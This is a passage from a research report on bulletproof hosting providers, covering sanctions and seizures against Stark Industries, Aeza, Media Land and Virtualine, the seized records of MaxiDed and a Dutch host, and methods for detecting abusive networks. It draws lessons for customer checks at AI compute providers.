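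Dutch authorities suspect the two men of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities, which breaches the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977, according to the law firm Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026). DutchNews' *Two Dutch men arrested for aiding Russian cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the most serious breaches carry up to six years in prison.

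A sanctions violation should be easier to prove than the charges of aiding particular crimes that failed against CyberBunker's operators. The Dutch prosecutors can concentrate on whether the accused supplied servers and connections to people on a sanctions list, whatever those people's customers did with them. They will presumably still have to show that the accused knew who was behind WorkTitans.

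#### What the accused say

Nesterenko denies the allegations. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting "was not intended to evade sanctions" and that WorkTitans had the hardware and customers before the sanctions appeared. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, he says he ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions came into force. Zinad has never responded to KrebsOnSecurity's requests for comment.

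The dates do not settle whether the accused broke the law. KrebsOnSecurity places the transfer in the two weeks between the leak and the sanctions, which fits Nesterenko's claim. RIPE's records show addresses going to WorkTitans only from 29 May, but a buyer can take over servers before anyone updates the address records. If an independent company really bought the business before 20 May, supplying that company was probably legal. If the Neculitis still controlled the business or received its income, an earlier date would not help the accused much. Address records and traffic cannot show whether they did, but the administrative records that FIOD seized might.

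The relationship between the two Dutch companies is also disputed. FIOD describes the older man as WorkTitans' director and indirect sole shareholder, while KrebsOnSecurity reports that both men controlled it. KrebsOnSecurity also reports that Zinad had a MIRhosting email address and that Nesterenko once introduced him as part of MIRhosting's legal team. Nesterenko says Zinad was never an employee and only helped with some business tasks.

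MIRhosting says that it provided WorkTitans only with server space, power and network connectivity, through a third party's data centre, and had no access to the customer's data or applications (*Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*, 2026, from The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future). Any colocation company could offer this defence. MIRhosting has temporarily suspended its services to WorkTitans.

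MIRhosting also disputes that attacks came from its network. De Volkskrant reviewed data showing that pro-Russian attackers had used the networks of MIRhosting and WorkTitans more than any others against Danish government bodies from 13 to 19 November 2025. MIRhosting replied that a review of its October and November traffic had found 4,468 anomalies typical of attempts to overload a target, all aimed at addresses on its own network, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026). A server can direct an attack without sending much traffic itself, so the review does not rule out everything the newspaper reported. FIOD was still investigating in June 2026.

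A colocation company, which supplies space and power for servers, can check who a customer is without seeing the customer's data. When a recruitment firm takes over hundreds of servers from a host that the EU is about to sanction, the colocation company can ask who owns the firm and where its money comes from. But if, as KrebsOnSecurity reports, the same man ran the colocation company and helped control the recruitment firm, this check would have been worthless unless someone outside both companies had made it.

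#### What the seizure achieved

Customers of THE.Hosting received a message after the raid saying that the data on their servers could not be recovered. The network stayed up. In *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*, ELLIO, a company that uses decoy machines to record attacks, counted about 20 attacking addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after that. This was the network's normal rate. On 26 May WorkTitans was still announcing 484 address blocks to the rest of the internet.

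However, about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen the network use in the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet since the seizure, and none of the network's ranges had reappeared under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had "shrunk, not relocated". The lost ranges are probably a better guide to the damage than the unchanged rate of attacks, because a few dozen machines can produce that many scans, while 484 blocks contain more than 100,000 addresses. ELLIO also thinks that at least some of the scanning came from a customer unconnected with NoName057(16), so the scanning is weak evidence of whether the attacks that prompted the investigation continued.

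The Russian side of the business escaped the raid. UFO Hosting's network in Moscow was still connected on 26 May, and ELLIO had recorded a little scanning from it two days earlier.

### Zservers, Aeza and Media Land

The other sanctioned hosts were Russian, and only one of them, Zservers, is known to have lost servers to the police. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it for supporting LockBit, a group that locks victims' files and demands a ransom. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in the same week, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. The police had almost certainly prepared the seizure before the sanctions, because the two came so close together. They could also reach the machines without Russia's help.

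#### Aeza

The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group and its leaders on 1 July 2025. According to Intel 471, Aeza had hosted a ransomware group, several programs that steal passwords and other data, and a criminal marketplace called BlackSprut. After the sanctions, Aeza kept operating through Hypercore, a front company registered in Britain, until the United States sanctioned Hypercore too in November 2025, four to five months later. Registering a British company usually takes a few days, so a host can change names much faster than a government can respond.

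Aeza also kept an important supplier in a US-allied country. In a second study, Recorded Future (2025) reported in November, four months after Aeza was sanctioned, that the German company aurologic was providing network connections and data centre services to many high-risk hosts, including Aeza and Virtualine (discussed below). US sanctions mainly bind Americans and transactions that pass through the United States, so a German company that continued to supply Aeza was not necessarily breaking the law, although it risked being sanctioned itself.

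Later evidence on Aeza is limited. In July 2026, rud.is (2026), a site that monitors suspicious networks, reported that one Aeza network had fallen from 1,858 visible machines to none. An outside observer can't tell from this drop alone whether the machines were shut down or moved to another network.

#### Media Land

Alexander Volosovik, a Russian known online as Yalishanda, owned Media Land, a bulletproof host whose internal business records have leaked. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned him and his companies on 19 November 2025. In its announcement, *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, Britain's National Crime Agency predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them.

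The first known major interruption to Volosovik's service came five months later, and Russian authorities may have caused it. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a criminal forum that the service had been down for several days. Intel 471 then found a Moscow court record, dated 30 April, about an appeal against his house arrest. The case concerned payment instruments and related fraud, and Intel 471 does not link it to the foreign sanctions, so the outage should not be credited to them.

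Much of the service survived its owner's arrest. Intel 471 had identified 2,240 customer domains that were active before the arrest. In June 1,439 of them were still active, and 1,156 of those (80 percent, or about half of the original total) still led to machines that it associates with Volosovik. Many phishing sites are short-lived, so the arrest probably caused only some of the losses. Volosovik had rented the machines from 19 hosting companies, and Intel 471 saw no sign that anyone had seized them. Intel 471 suggests that an associate may have been running part of the service, or that customers were using what Volosovik had already set up.

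The EU sanctioned Volosovik and two of his companies on 13 July 2026. The next day, US prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment accusing him and two other Russians of causing $62 million in losses to victims in 21 states. The United States had therefore charged him well before it sanctioned him, but could not arrest him while he stayed in Russia. It has since offered a $10 million reward for information about the three.

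### Virtualine

If the US government's account is right, Virtualine is the clearest case of a host that did not enforce its written use policy. In September 2024 it told a user of a criminal forum that customers could use its servers for "all illegal/black hat activities", including phishing, card fraud and spam. The only exceptions were child abuse material and terrorism, which CyberBunker had also banned.

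The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) alleges that Virtualine knowingly broke its own ban. In about December 2025 it gave an internet address to a forum where users sold sexual images of children and adults. Beginning in January, complaints came from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a second site, where their customers could upload and download the material.

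The help with the second site is the most damaging part of the allegation, because a host could hardly claim ignorance about a customer whose new website it was helping to build. A host that only ignores complaints might say that it never read them, as CyberBunker's operators did with most of theirs. No court has tried these claims. According to Martin, the Department of Justice neither named Virtualine's operators nor announced charges against anyone when it seized the domain.

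A written policy is very weak evidence that a provider checks its customers. Any provider can easily publish one, and even a host that advertises to criminals may find it useful to show to its suppliers. The provider's response to a specific complaint is much better evidence. Such evidence will seldom exist for AI compute providers, because they will receive few complaints about training runs.

Virtualine also offered a change of company as a service to its customers, whereas Stark's owners had allegedly used new companies to protect their own business. From March 2026 it offered an "additional protection plan" for customers about whom it had received an official police request. It promised to move the customer's servers to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch them back on. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, points out that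 the advertisement does not show that the plan ever worked.

On 27 October 2026 the Department of Justice announced that it had seized virtualine.net. The FBI led the investigation with help from German, Dutch and British police, according to *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (Markovic, 2026).

The service probably survived, at least at first. The Department of Justice acknowledged in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting the forum's second site. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) quotes a warning from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that seizing a domain does not establish that the operator has stopped working or that customers have lost their servers. A week after the announcement, Wes had found no evidence that Virtualine had used its protection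 plan to restore any customer, though that may only mean that few had lost anything. Wes also cautions that the return of a customer's site would not prove that Virtualine had recovered, because the customer could have used its own backups and rented a server elsewhere.

Losing a website might not hurt Virtualine much, because its largest customers presumably have other ways to reach it. In 2026 it received almost a fifth of all the illicit money that TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts. One Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44 percent of the direct payments Virtualine received that year, and an extortion scheme based on sexual images accounted for nearly 17 percent.

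### From sanctions to seizure

| Host | Sanctions | What authorities seized | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | February 2025, by the US, Britain and Australia | 127 servers, by Dutch police | Same week |
| Stark Industries | 20 May 2025, by the EU | More than 800 servers, by Dutch investigators | 363 days |
| Aeza | 1 July 2025, by the US | No seizure reported | None |
| Media Land | 19 November 2025, by the US, Britain and Australia | No seizure reported | None |
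| Virtualine | None reported | Its main domain name, October 2026 | Does not apply |

Stark's owners renamed their business in nine days, but its activity did not fully move to the new network number until November 2025. Many of the servers probably never moved. A year after the sanctions, FIOD found more than 800 of them in two Dutch data centres, held by a company that researchers had publicly linked to Stark nine months earlier. Renaming a host can thus delay enforcement considerably without putting its servers beyond the authorities' reach.

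If investigators took a year to arrive, an AI developer using a front company could finish several three-month training runs first. Seizing the chips afterwards would not recover a model that the developer had already copied elsewhere.

Both server seizures took place in the Netherlands, which has enforced its sanctions laws unusually actively, or at least visibly. DutchNews reports that, according to FIOD, Dutch authorities have fined or prosecuted more than 100 companies for breaching sanctions on Russia since the invasion. Investigators could pursue Stark's alleged helpers for sanctions offences, but they could seize the servers only because the machines were in the Netherlands. They could not seize the part of Stark's business that moved to Moscow.

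When a host's home state does not cooperate, sanctions therefore work mainly through its foreign suppliers. They can deprive it of servers, network connections and banking in the countries that impose them, and make it risky for anyone there to help. Sanctions put little pressure on a host that keeps its machines at home and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Governments also weaken sanctions when they act separately. The EU sanctioned Media Land almost eight months after the United States, Britain and Australia did, and until then European companies had no reason under EU sanctions to stop supplying it.

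## Business records from inside bulletproof hosts

Court cases and sanctions lists reveal little about where a bulletproof host gets its servers or how much it earns. The host's own business records can show both, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers have obtained records from at least three hosts. Police seized MaxiDed's records in 2018, Dutch investigators copied a second company's in 2020, and a hacker leaked Media Land's in 2025.

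### The MaxiDed databases

MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, started as a small ordinary host and began advertising servers for abuse in 2011. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators restored its customer database from the seized servers and gave Noroozian and colleagues access. The database covers more than seven years and includes 14,702 server orders and about 64,600 payments.

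A criminal business might keep false books, so the researchers compared the records with outside evidence. Investigators had tapped MaxiDed's management server for over two years before the raid, and the intercepted data agreed with the seized data. Every server offer in the Internet Archive's copies of MaxiDed's shop also appeared in the database. For more than 50 offers, the researchers configured the same machine on the supplier's website and found that MaxiDed had recorded its price correctly.

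The payment records matched outside evidence less closely. WebMoney, an online payment service, gave the police ten days of transactions for one account, and these matched only 17 of the 31 payments MaxiDed had recorded. Noroozian and colleagues do not explain the other 14. The payment records also have a 135-day gap in 2011, and about 3 percent of server orders refer to offers missing from the database. Most of these inconsistencies date from the first two years. The wiretap makes large-scale falsification unlikely, but the figures for suppliers are probably more reliable than those for early income and costs.

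### A marketplace for other companies' servers

MaxiDed ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies. It had no network or internet addresses of its own. The merchants copied many listings from the hosting companies' public auction pages. For each server, the merchant ticked which of 12 activities to allow, such as selling counterfeit medicines, scanning the internet for weak points or sending traffic under a false source address. The public list did not include control servers for botnets, but MaxiDed's staff offered them to one of the researchers in a live chat.

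A customer paid MaxiDed in advance. MaxiDed kept 20 percent and paid the rest to a merchant, who then rented the machine from a hosting company. The customer did not know a merchant was involved, and the hosting company dealt only with the merchant.

Under this arrangement, the merchants risked being caught by a supplier, while MaxiDed found the customers and handled their money. Two merchants provided 89 percent of the offers that allowed abuse and made about 70 percent of the sales. MaxiDed provided only 29 such offers itself. Most merchants earned little, and three of the 14 received nothing.

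Only 3,066 of the 14,931 offers that allowed abuse, or about 20 percent, ever sold. Merchants rented a server only after selling it, so an unsold listing cost almost nothing and left no machine idle. The low sales do mean that MaxiDed had enough companies to rent from but too few customers.

### The companies that supplied it

Noroozian and colleagues traced the internet addresses of servers sold by five merchants, who together made 94 percent of the sales that allowed abuse. The addresses belonged to 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these companies hosted half of the servers sold for abuse, and 57 hosted 80 percent.

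The researchers doubt that pressure on those 15 companies would have stopped the trade. The two leading merchants shared only five of the 15, so no supplier seems to have offered anything that merchants could not find elsewhere. The merchant who specialised in the riskiest servers moved from one supplier to another, perhaps as complaints mounted, and never ran out of machines.

Most merchants apparently had no reseller agreement with their suppliers and bought servers as ordinary retail customers. The researchers searched the public address records for a sample of 220 servers from 22 reputable hosting companies. Only 24 percent of the entries named anyone downstream of the hosting company, and none named MaxiDed, so the best detection methods of the time would have missed most of these servers.

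The suppliers did cut off about 19 percent of all servers before the lease ended, usually because of complaints. The share was 16 percent even for servers on which MaxiDed's merchants had not allowed abuse, since some customers bought these cheaper machines and abused them anyway. Most of the servers sold for abuse ran for their whole lease. Noroozian and colleagues did not study what each supplier knew, so some of the 394 suppliers may have suspected abuse and ignored it to keep collecting rent.

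### Prepayment, the abuse fee and prices

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if their server was cut off early, so they bore the risk of a takedown. They limited this risk by taking shorter leases for riskier activities. The median payment period was 91 days for servers that allowed no abuse and 31 days for servers that allowed traffic with false source addresses. When a supplier cut off a server that allowed such traffic, the customer lost a median of six prepaid days.

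MaxiDed charged extra for some kinds of help. One customer complained that MaxiDed had known what his server was for and should not have let it be suspended. The staff offered to switch it back on for a $300 "abuse fee". Another customer admitted that he had been running a botnet control server and attack software, which might be causing complaints, and asked for a fresh installation, which the staff completed within minutes.

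Permission to commit abuse was fairly cheap. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, a markup of 54 percent. For virtual machines, the median was $35 with abuse allowed and $25 without, a markup of 40 percent. Riskier activities cost more. Servers that allowed false source addresses had a median price of $174, about three and a half times the $50 median for all servers that allowed no abuse. These are asking prices for groups of offers, not identical machines, so some of the difference may reflect better hardware.

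Other hosts may have charged much more. Hackers who broke into the host MskHost said it charged criminals five times its normal price, according to TechNadu's *‘MskHost’ Taken Down by Hacktivists*. This is only the hackers' claim, but a large markup is plausible where one seller faces little competition. MaxiDed's merchants, by contrast, competed with each other for too few customers and did not have to pay for lost servers.

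### A thin margin

MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid the bills. The table gives both businesses' accounts in thousands of dollars. MaxiDed's costs are its payments to merchants and to its own suppliers.

| Year | MaxiDed's revenue | MaxiDed's costs | MaxiDed's profit | DepFile's profit |
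|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 80 | 1 | 79 | No data |
| 2012 | 345 | 72 | 273 | No data |
| 2013 | 458 | 180 | 278 | 86 |
| 2014 | 420 | 329 | 91 | 934 |
| 2015 | 615 | 571 | 44 | 809 |
| 2016 | 733 | 726 | 7 | 965 |
| 2017 | 566 | 873 | −306 | 1,157 |
| 2018, to May | 178 | 363 | −185 | 417 |
| Total | 3,395 | 3,115 | 281 | 4,369 |

MaxiDed made a total profit of $280,618 on revenue of about $3.4 million, a margin of 8.3 percent. Its costs were $3,114,825, so a 9 percent increase in costs (280,618 ÷ 3,114,825) would have eliminated the profit if prices and sales had stayed the same.

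The true margin was lower, because the records leave out wages, offices and equipment. They probably also understate the early costs, since a company that resold servers can hardly have spent only $1,312 on them in 2011 while taking in $80,000.

If DepFile had paid the $399,123 it owed MaxiDed, MaxiDed's profit before wages would have risen to $679,741, or 18 percent of the higher revenue, and a 22 percent increase in costs would have erased it. Even with DepFile's payment, the owners would have had less than $100,000 a year to cover staff and everything else.

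Noroozian and colleagues conclude that higher operating costs might make such a business unsustainable. MaxiDed's accounts give some reason to doubt this. The company lost $491,000 in its last 17 months. Even if DepFile had run up its whole debt to MaxiDed in that period and paid it, MaxiDed would still have lost about $92,000. Its owners kept it open anyway. They were making around a million dollars a year from DepFile, which needed servers, and the researchers suggest that MaxiDed may have been worth more to them as a cheap supplier than as a business.

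#### What compliance would cost a reseller

MaxiDed made an average profit of about $41 from each of its 6,782 paying customers over the whole period. An identity check costing more than that per customer would have eliminated its profit. MaxiDed would never have run such checks willingly, but an honest reseller with similar margins and small customers would also have a strong reason to skip them, particularly if its competitors skipped them.

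If a legal duty applied to every reseller, however, they could all raise their prices. To recover a 9 percent rise in costs, MaxiDed would have needed to charge about $12 more a month for its median physical server with abuse allowed, an increase a successful criminal would hardly notice. Compliance costs alone are therefore unlikely to drive customers away, and if only honest companies bear them, dishonest ones gain a price advantage.

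Checking who owns a company that wants to rent AI compute costs about the same for one server as for ten thousand chips, so the expense is trivial next to the price of a large cluster. A provider with thin margins therefore has little excuse for not checking a customer who is training a frontier model. Thin margins are a more serious obstacle for resellers that rent a few chips at a time to people fine-tuning a model or running an open-weight one.

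### Getting paid and paying suppliers

MaxiDed offered 23 ways to pay over the years. Customers paid $1.49 million through WebMoney and $1.32 million directly in Bitcoin, together more than 80 percent of its revenue. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use during 2015, and the company dropped it completely in early 2018. By then it had added eight more cryptocurrencies. Noroozian and colleagues think that WebMoney would have been a choke point in the early years, but that cryptocurrency has made it much harder to cut off a host's income.

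MaxiDed's outgoing payments were easier to block than its incoming ones. It paid its merchants only through WebMoney and one other payment service, and its suppliers through WebMoney and PayPal. If these accounts had been closed, MaxiDed could still have collected Bitcoin, but it would have lost its usual means of buying servers. It might have found a replacement, but a host that rents from legitimate companies has to pay them in a form they accept. A front company that rents AI chips has to do the same. However the front company's own customers pay, a cloud company can require the front company to pay by bank transfer from an account in its verified name.

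Noroozian and colleagues consider other targets for the police. Nobody outside MaxiDed could have identified its two leading merchants, who were otherwise an obvious target. The remaining option was to take down the marketplace itself. Such takedowns are rare and hard to repeat, and the merchants could have moved to another marketplace. The researchers still think this may be the best option, partly because MaxiDed advertised openly. A credible threat of prosecution would force similar companies to spend more on secrecy, even if police raided few of them.

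### How a Dutch host handled 1.3 million complaints

*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) examines how a host decides which complaints to take seriously, a question the MaxiDed study barely covers. The host, unnamed in the paper, was a company with its own data centre in the Netherlands. Police, security researchers and journalists had all called it bulletproof. FIOD, the Dutch service that later made the arrests in the Stark case, raided the company in September 2020 and copied its records.

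The company had received about 1.3 million complaints in nine years. The researchers found evidence that it had told the customer concerned for only 2.6 percent of them. Copyright holders had sent more than three-quarters of the complaints and were almost always ignored. Excluding their complaints, the figure was 9.7 percent. These rates could be somewhat off, since staff appear to have deleted some emails and dealt with some complaints by phone, but when in doubt the researchers assumed that the company had told the customer. Telling the customer is also a low standard, because the customer could ignore the complaint.

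| Complaints | Share passed on to the customer |
|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 0.4% |
| Port scanning and comment spam | 3.9% |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 8.6% |
| Botnet control servers and attacks that overload a target | 11.1% |
| Spam | 19.0% |
| Child sexual abuse material and other harmful content | 45.6% |

The company reacted mainly to organizations that could damage its business. It forwarded 84 percent of Spamhaus's reports about botnet control servers and 60 percent of its reports about spam. In 2011 it told one customer that it "didn't care" when Spamhaus first put his addresses on its blocklist. Spamhaus then listed every address the company had, and thousands of its other customers could no longer send email. The company also responded to many complaints forwarded by Level 3, a network it exchanged traffic with, perhaps because it feared losing the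 connection.

Government pressure had a similar effect. The company forwarded 66 percent of complaints about child sexual abuse material in 2019 and 85 percent in 2020, when the Dutch authorities were pressing hosts to act. It told customers it was forwarding these complaints only because the authorities demanded it.

Even so, the company almost never dropped a customer. Bijmans and colleagues found only four contracts that it ended over abuse, all because of attacks that could harm its own network. One reseller drew more than 18,000 complaints and kept its servers. The company told another reseller it was being thrown out for offering bulletproof hosting, but then kept doing business with it. The company survived the raid and was still operating in 2025.

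Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to call the company bulletproof because they found no sign that it had set out to enable abuse, only that it did as little as it could. This would make it a permissive provider, but it isn't a clear case of one. After complaints from the English Premier League, it once offered to move a customer's server to a "more offshore" address, which goes well beyond inattention.

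These records are probably the closest historical match to a cloud company that would rather not check its customers. They suggest that such a company would comply when a party with power over its business insisted, and would do no more than that party could verify. A million complaints from copyright holders had less effect on the host than a blocklist that stopped its other customers from sending email. A blocklist would not threaten an AI compute provider in the same way, so the pressure would have to come from a regulator or a supplier it could not replace, such as a chip maker.

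### Media Land's leaked files

In 2025, an unidentified hacker published the records of Media Land, Alexander Volosovik's company. According to *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025), the files list customers, the servers they bought and how they paid, with some entries as recent as that February. They confirm that Media Land hosted phishing kits, control servers for malicious software, and sites where ransomware groups published stolen data.

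The files could help investigators identify customers who never gave a name, which the raid on CyberBunker often did not do. A record may lead to such a customer by connecting a payment to a server and the server to an attack. Cimpanu expects the files to contain personal details in some cases.

The Media Land files are weaker evidence about the economics of the trade. Cimpanu reports no prices or profits, and no evidence comparable to the MaxiDed wiretap supports the files' accuracy. A hacker can remove or change files before publishing them. On a criminal forum, Volosovik admitted only that Media Land was having a technical problem.

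The US indictment of Volosovik alleges that Media Land also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. So although the Russian host had a data centre company among its subsidiaries, it seems to have kept some machines in countries that later helped investigate or sanction it.

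### What carries over to AI compute

Hundreds of legitimate companies hosted MaxiDed's customers, apparently without having agreed to host abuse. They had no checks to refuse, because nobody asked them to look beyond the merchant who placed the order. If compute providers behave the same way, weak checks will matter more than open refusal, because a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny could use a reseller that rents chips from an ordinary provider.

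An identity check on the immediate customer would not have solved this problem. A merchant could have shown a real passport and paid from a real bank account, and the hosting company would still have known nothing about the botnet operator using the server. Egan and Heim's proposal that compute providers look into anyone their customers rent machines to is therefore essential.

MaxiDed's customers needed ordinary servers, usually one at a time, which hundreds of companies could supply. Someone training a frontier model needs thousands of connected chips, which far fewer companies can provide. A reseller placing such an order would also be one of its supplier's largest customers, and so harder to overlook. MaxiDed is a much closer precedent for small jobs that fall below a reporting threshold.

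MaxiDed is not representative of all bulletproof hosts. When police shut it down, it had 2,921 offers that allowed abuse, while the five similar hosts the researchers compared it with had at most 55 each. It probably got its servers in a typical way, since Spamhaus says modern bulletproof hosts generally buy what they need from legitimate companies through resellers. It is less certain that its prices and profits were typical, because they come from a single marketplace that had too many sellers and whose owners made most of their money elsewhere.

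## Network measurements: finding abusive hosts and testing takedowns

Researchers could study MaxiDed's accounts only because the police had seized them. To find hosts still in business, they have to rely on what other networks record, such as which addresses send spam and which domain names point to those addresses. Similar records can show whether abuse falls after a takedown.

### Scoring whole networks

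The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. The simplest way to look for a bulletproof host is to count how many of each network's addresses appear on blocklists. BGP Ranking, a public service run by the Luxembourg incident response centre CIRCL, scores networks this way. But a network gets a bad score only after someone has used it for abuse, and the score doesn't distinguish operators who welcomed abusers from those who overlooked them.

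In *ASwatch*, Konte, Perdisci and Feamster (2015) tried to find bulletproof networks from routing data alone, the announcements that networks exchange about how to reach their addresses. They assumed that bulletproof hosts often change upstream providers and announce some routes only briefly, while ordinary networks have more stable connections. Their system detected up to 93 percent of known malicious networks in tests, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. CIRCL's *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015) quotes a longer comparison, covering nearly three years, in which ASwatch detected only about 72 percent of the malicious networks and BGP Ranking about 34 percent.

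ASwatch's developers had only 15 known bulletproof networks to work with, according to *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017), so detecting one more or one fewer would change the detection rate by almost seven percentage points. At a 5 percent error rate, ASwatch would also flag about 2,100 legitimate networks among the roughly 42,000 that BGP Ranking scored, probably far more than the number of bulletproof networks. Its results could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they would be a poor reason to disconnect a network.

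Counts of abuse can also mislead because they partly reflect the size of the hosting industry. In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting botnet control servers, and a news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals. The Dutch hosting association replied that the country had a large hosting industry. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) tested this sort of explanation on phishing sites at 45,358 hosting companies. A few facts about each company's size and type of business explained 84 percent of the variation in the number of phishing sites. Criminals put most phishing sites in the hacked accounts of innocent customers, so size may explain less about servers that criminals rent for themselves.

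At some hosts, abuse is too concentrated for size to plausibly explain it. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* found up to 3,000 spam domains per 10,000 registered domains. But Korczyński and Noroozian (2023) warn in *Security Reputation Metrics* that such figures do not show a provider's intent, and that layers of resellers make it hard to work out which company to hold responsible.

### Sub-let address blocks

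By 2015 bulletproof hosts were already moving from their own networks to servers rented from legitimate companies. This weakened scores based on unstable routing and scores based on how much of a network's hosting is abusive. A host that rents servers sends its traffic over the supplier's network, so there is no unstable routing to detect, and its customers' abuse is a small part of everything the supplier hosts.

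Alrwais and colleagues looked up 30,000 blacklisted addresses in July 2016 to see how far this shift had gone. Only 50, or 0.17 percent, were in networks with scores bad enough to count as bulletproof. About a third of all the addresses were in blocks that a hosting company had sub-let to a client. Blacklists also include hacked machines, so many of these clients may have been innocent.

The researchers therefore tried to judge each sub-let block separately. A hosting company that sub-lets addresses can record the client in the regional registry, and the researchers collected 25 copies of the registries' records between December 2015 and August 2016. They added a database showing which domain names had pointed to which addresses, and when. They trained a program on 891 blocks that Spamhaus had linked to criminals and 818 that belonged to large hosting companies. The program used 14 features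 of each block, including its age, how much of it was in use and how quickly domains came and went. The blocks linked to criminals tended to be younger and fuller, and their domains changed more often.

In the main test, the researchers repeatedly trained the program on four-fifths of these examples and tested it on the rest. It found 98 percent of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5 percent of the blocks it flagged were clean. It did much worse on other examples. The researchers had obtained addresses from bulletproof hosts, mostly by buying servers, and the program flagged a third of the 21 sub-let blocks these led to. It also flagged 48 of 112 supposedly clean blocks, all from one cloud company.

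Both of the harder tests are slightly unfair. A block with one criminal tenant may be otherwise clean (one of the 21 belonged to Amazon), and the cloud company's blocks were so old that they had probably hosted some abuse. But Spamhaus's examples were probably easier to recognise than most, so the 98 percent is likely too high for hosts that take more care.

The researchers ran the program on all the sub-let blocks that seemed to be used for hosting, and it flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. More than half of these blocks were in 50 networks. The researchers checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one false alarm, but they had replaced any block they could not classify.

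This method assumes that hosting companies record their clients honestly. Alrwais and colleagues found that many did, but most of the records later checked for MaxiDed's servers named no client. The method is also slow. The program took an average of 130 days to flag blocks it had not flagged at the start, while blocks that hosting companies dropped had lasted an average of 120 days. A host that changes blocks often can therefore drop them before the program flags them. The program flagged only 44 of about 7,000 blocks at ColoCrossing, an American company that often moved blocks among its subsidiaries. The researchers could not tell whether the company did so to avoid detection.

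Blocklists can also be too slow. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a Russian hosting company whose addresses sent phishing emails so briefly that the addresses were unlikely to appear on established blocklists.

Alrwais and colleagues also tested how carefully hosting companies check resellers. They applied to two companies' reseller programmes under an invented name and had servers within days. One company confirmed the phone number by text message, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. The sample is very small, but it is direct evidence of what some hosting companies do when nobody requires a real check. The two companies charged $79 and $215 a month for a single server, so they had little reason to spend money on checking.

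Attackers have continued to abuse legitimate networks. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers about 1.36 million domains used in attacks and recommends automated takedowns coordinated with networks such as Cloudflare and AWS because of the scale of misuse there. Cloudflare is a content delivery network, so even a correct count of domains there may not identify the company that rents out the servers.

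### CyberBunker seen from outside

CyberBunker's upstream connections never changed, and Kopp and colleagues concluded that routing data would not have revealed it, although methods that score whole networks might be expected to find a host with its own addresses and network. They looked at its websites and traffic instead.

The researchers found 1,159 domains that had led to CyberBunker's addresses, and archived pages for 468 of them. They sorted the pages by hand.

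| Type of page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs, mostly with automatically generated text | 152 | 32% |
| Parked domains | 112 | 24% |
| No category, such as empty pages and errors | 77 | 16% |
| Shops | 37 | 8% |
| Drugs | 33 | 7% |
| Business services | 31 | 7% |
| Other | 26 | 6% |

The shops and drug pages, which sold narcotics and counterfeit goods, made up 15 percent of the total. Adding the blogs, which existed to attract traffic, raises the share that looked suspicious to 47 percent. The seized servers indicated much more criminal use, and the BGH accepted that criminals had used the great majority of the rented space. An outsider relying on a survey of domains would have seriously underestimated how criminal CyberBunker was, because such a survey misses darknet markets, which do not use ordinary domain names, and botnet control servers, which may have no web page.

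Kopp and colleagues found stronger evidence in six weeks of traffic samples from the summer of 2019, obtained from a large carrier and an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. The samples did not include the contents of any message, but they showed that someone in the bunker was scanning more than 22 million addresses for a weakness in routers. CyberBunker's web traffic also contained many more packets of 200 to 300 bytes than that of two large ordinary hosts, a pattern that might have come from commands to infected computers.

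The researchers gave no figure for the share of traffic that was abusive. That share would be hard to estimate because an encrypted visit to a drug shop looks much like a visit to any other shop. They also already knew which host they were examining, and left open whether the same patterns could identify an unknown one.

### Seizures of attack-for-hire sites

Measuring a takedown's effect is easier in one respect, because researchers know when the takedown happened. They still have to work out what would have happened without it, and whether the abuse stopped or moved elsewhere. Criminologists call such a move displacement.

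*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It covers attack-for-hire services, websites where customers pay a few dollars a month to overload other people's connections with traffic. The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest services on 14 December 2022, and authorities seized another 13 on 5 May 2023. The study compares four sets of attack counts from July 2021 to June 2023.

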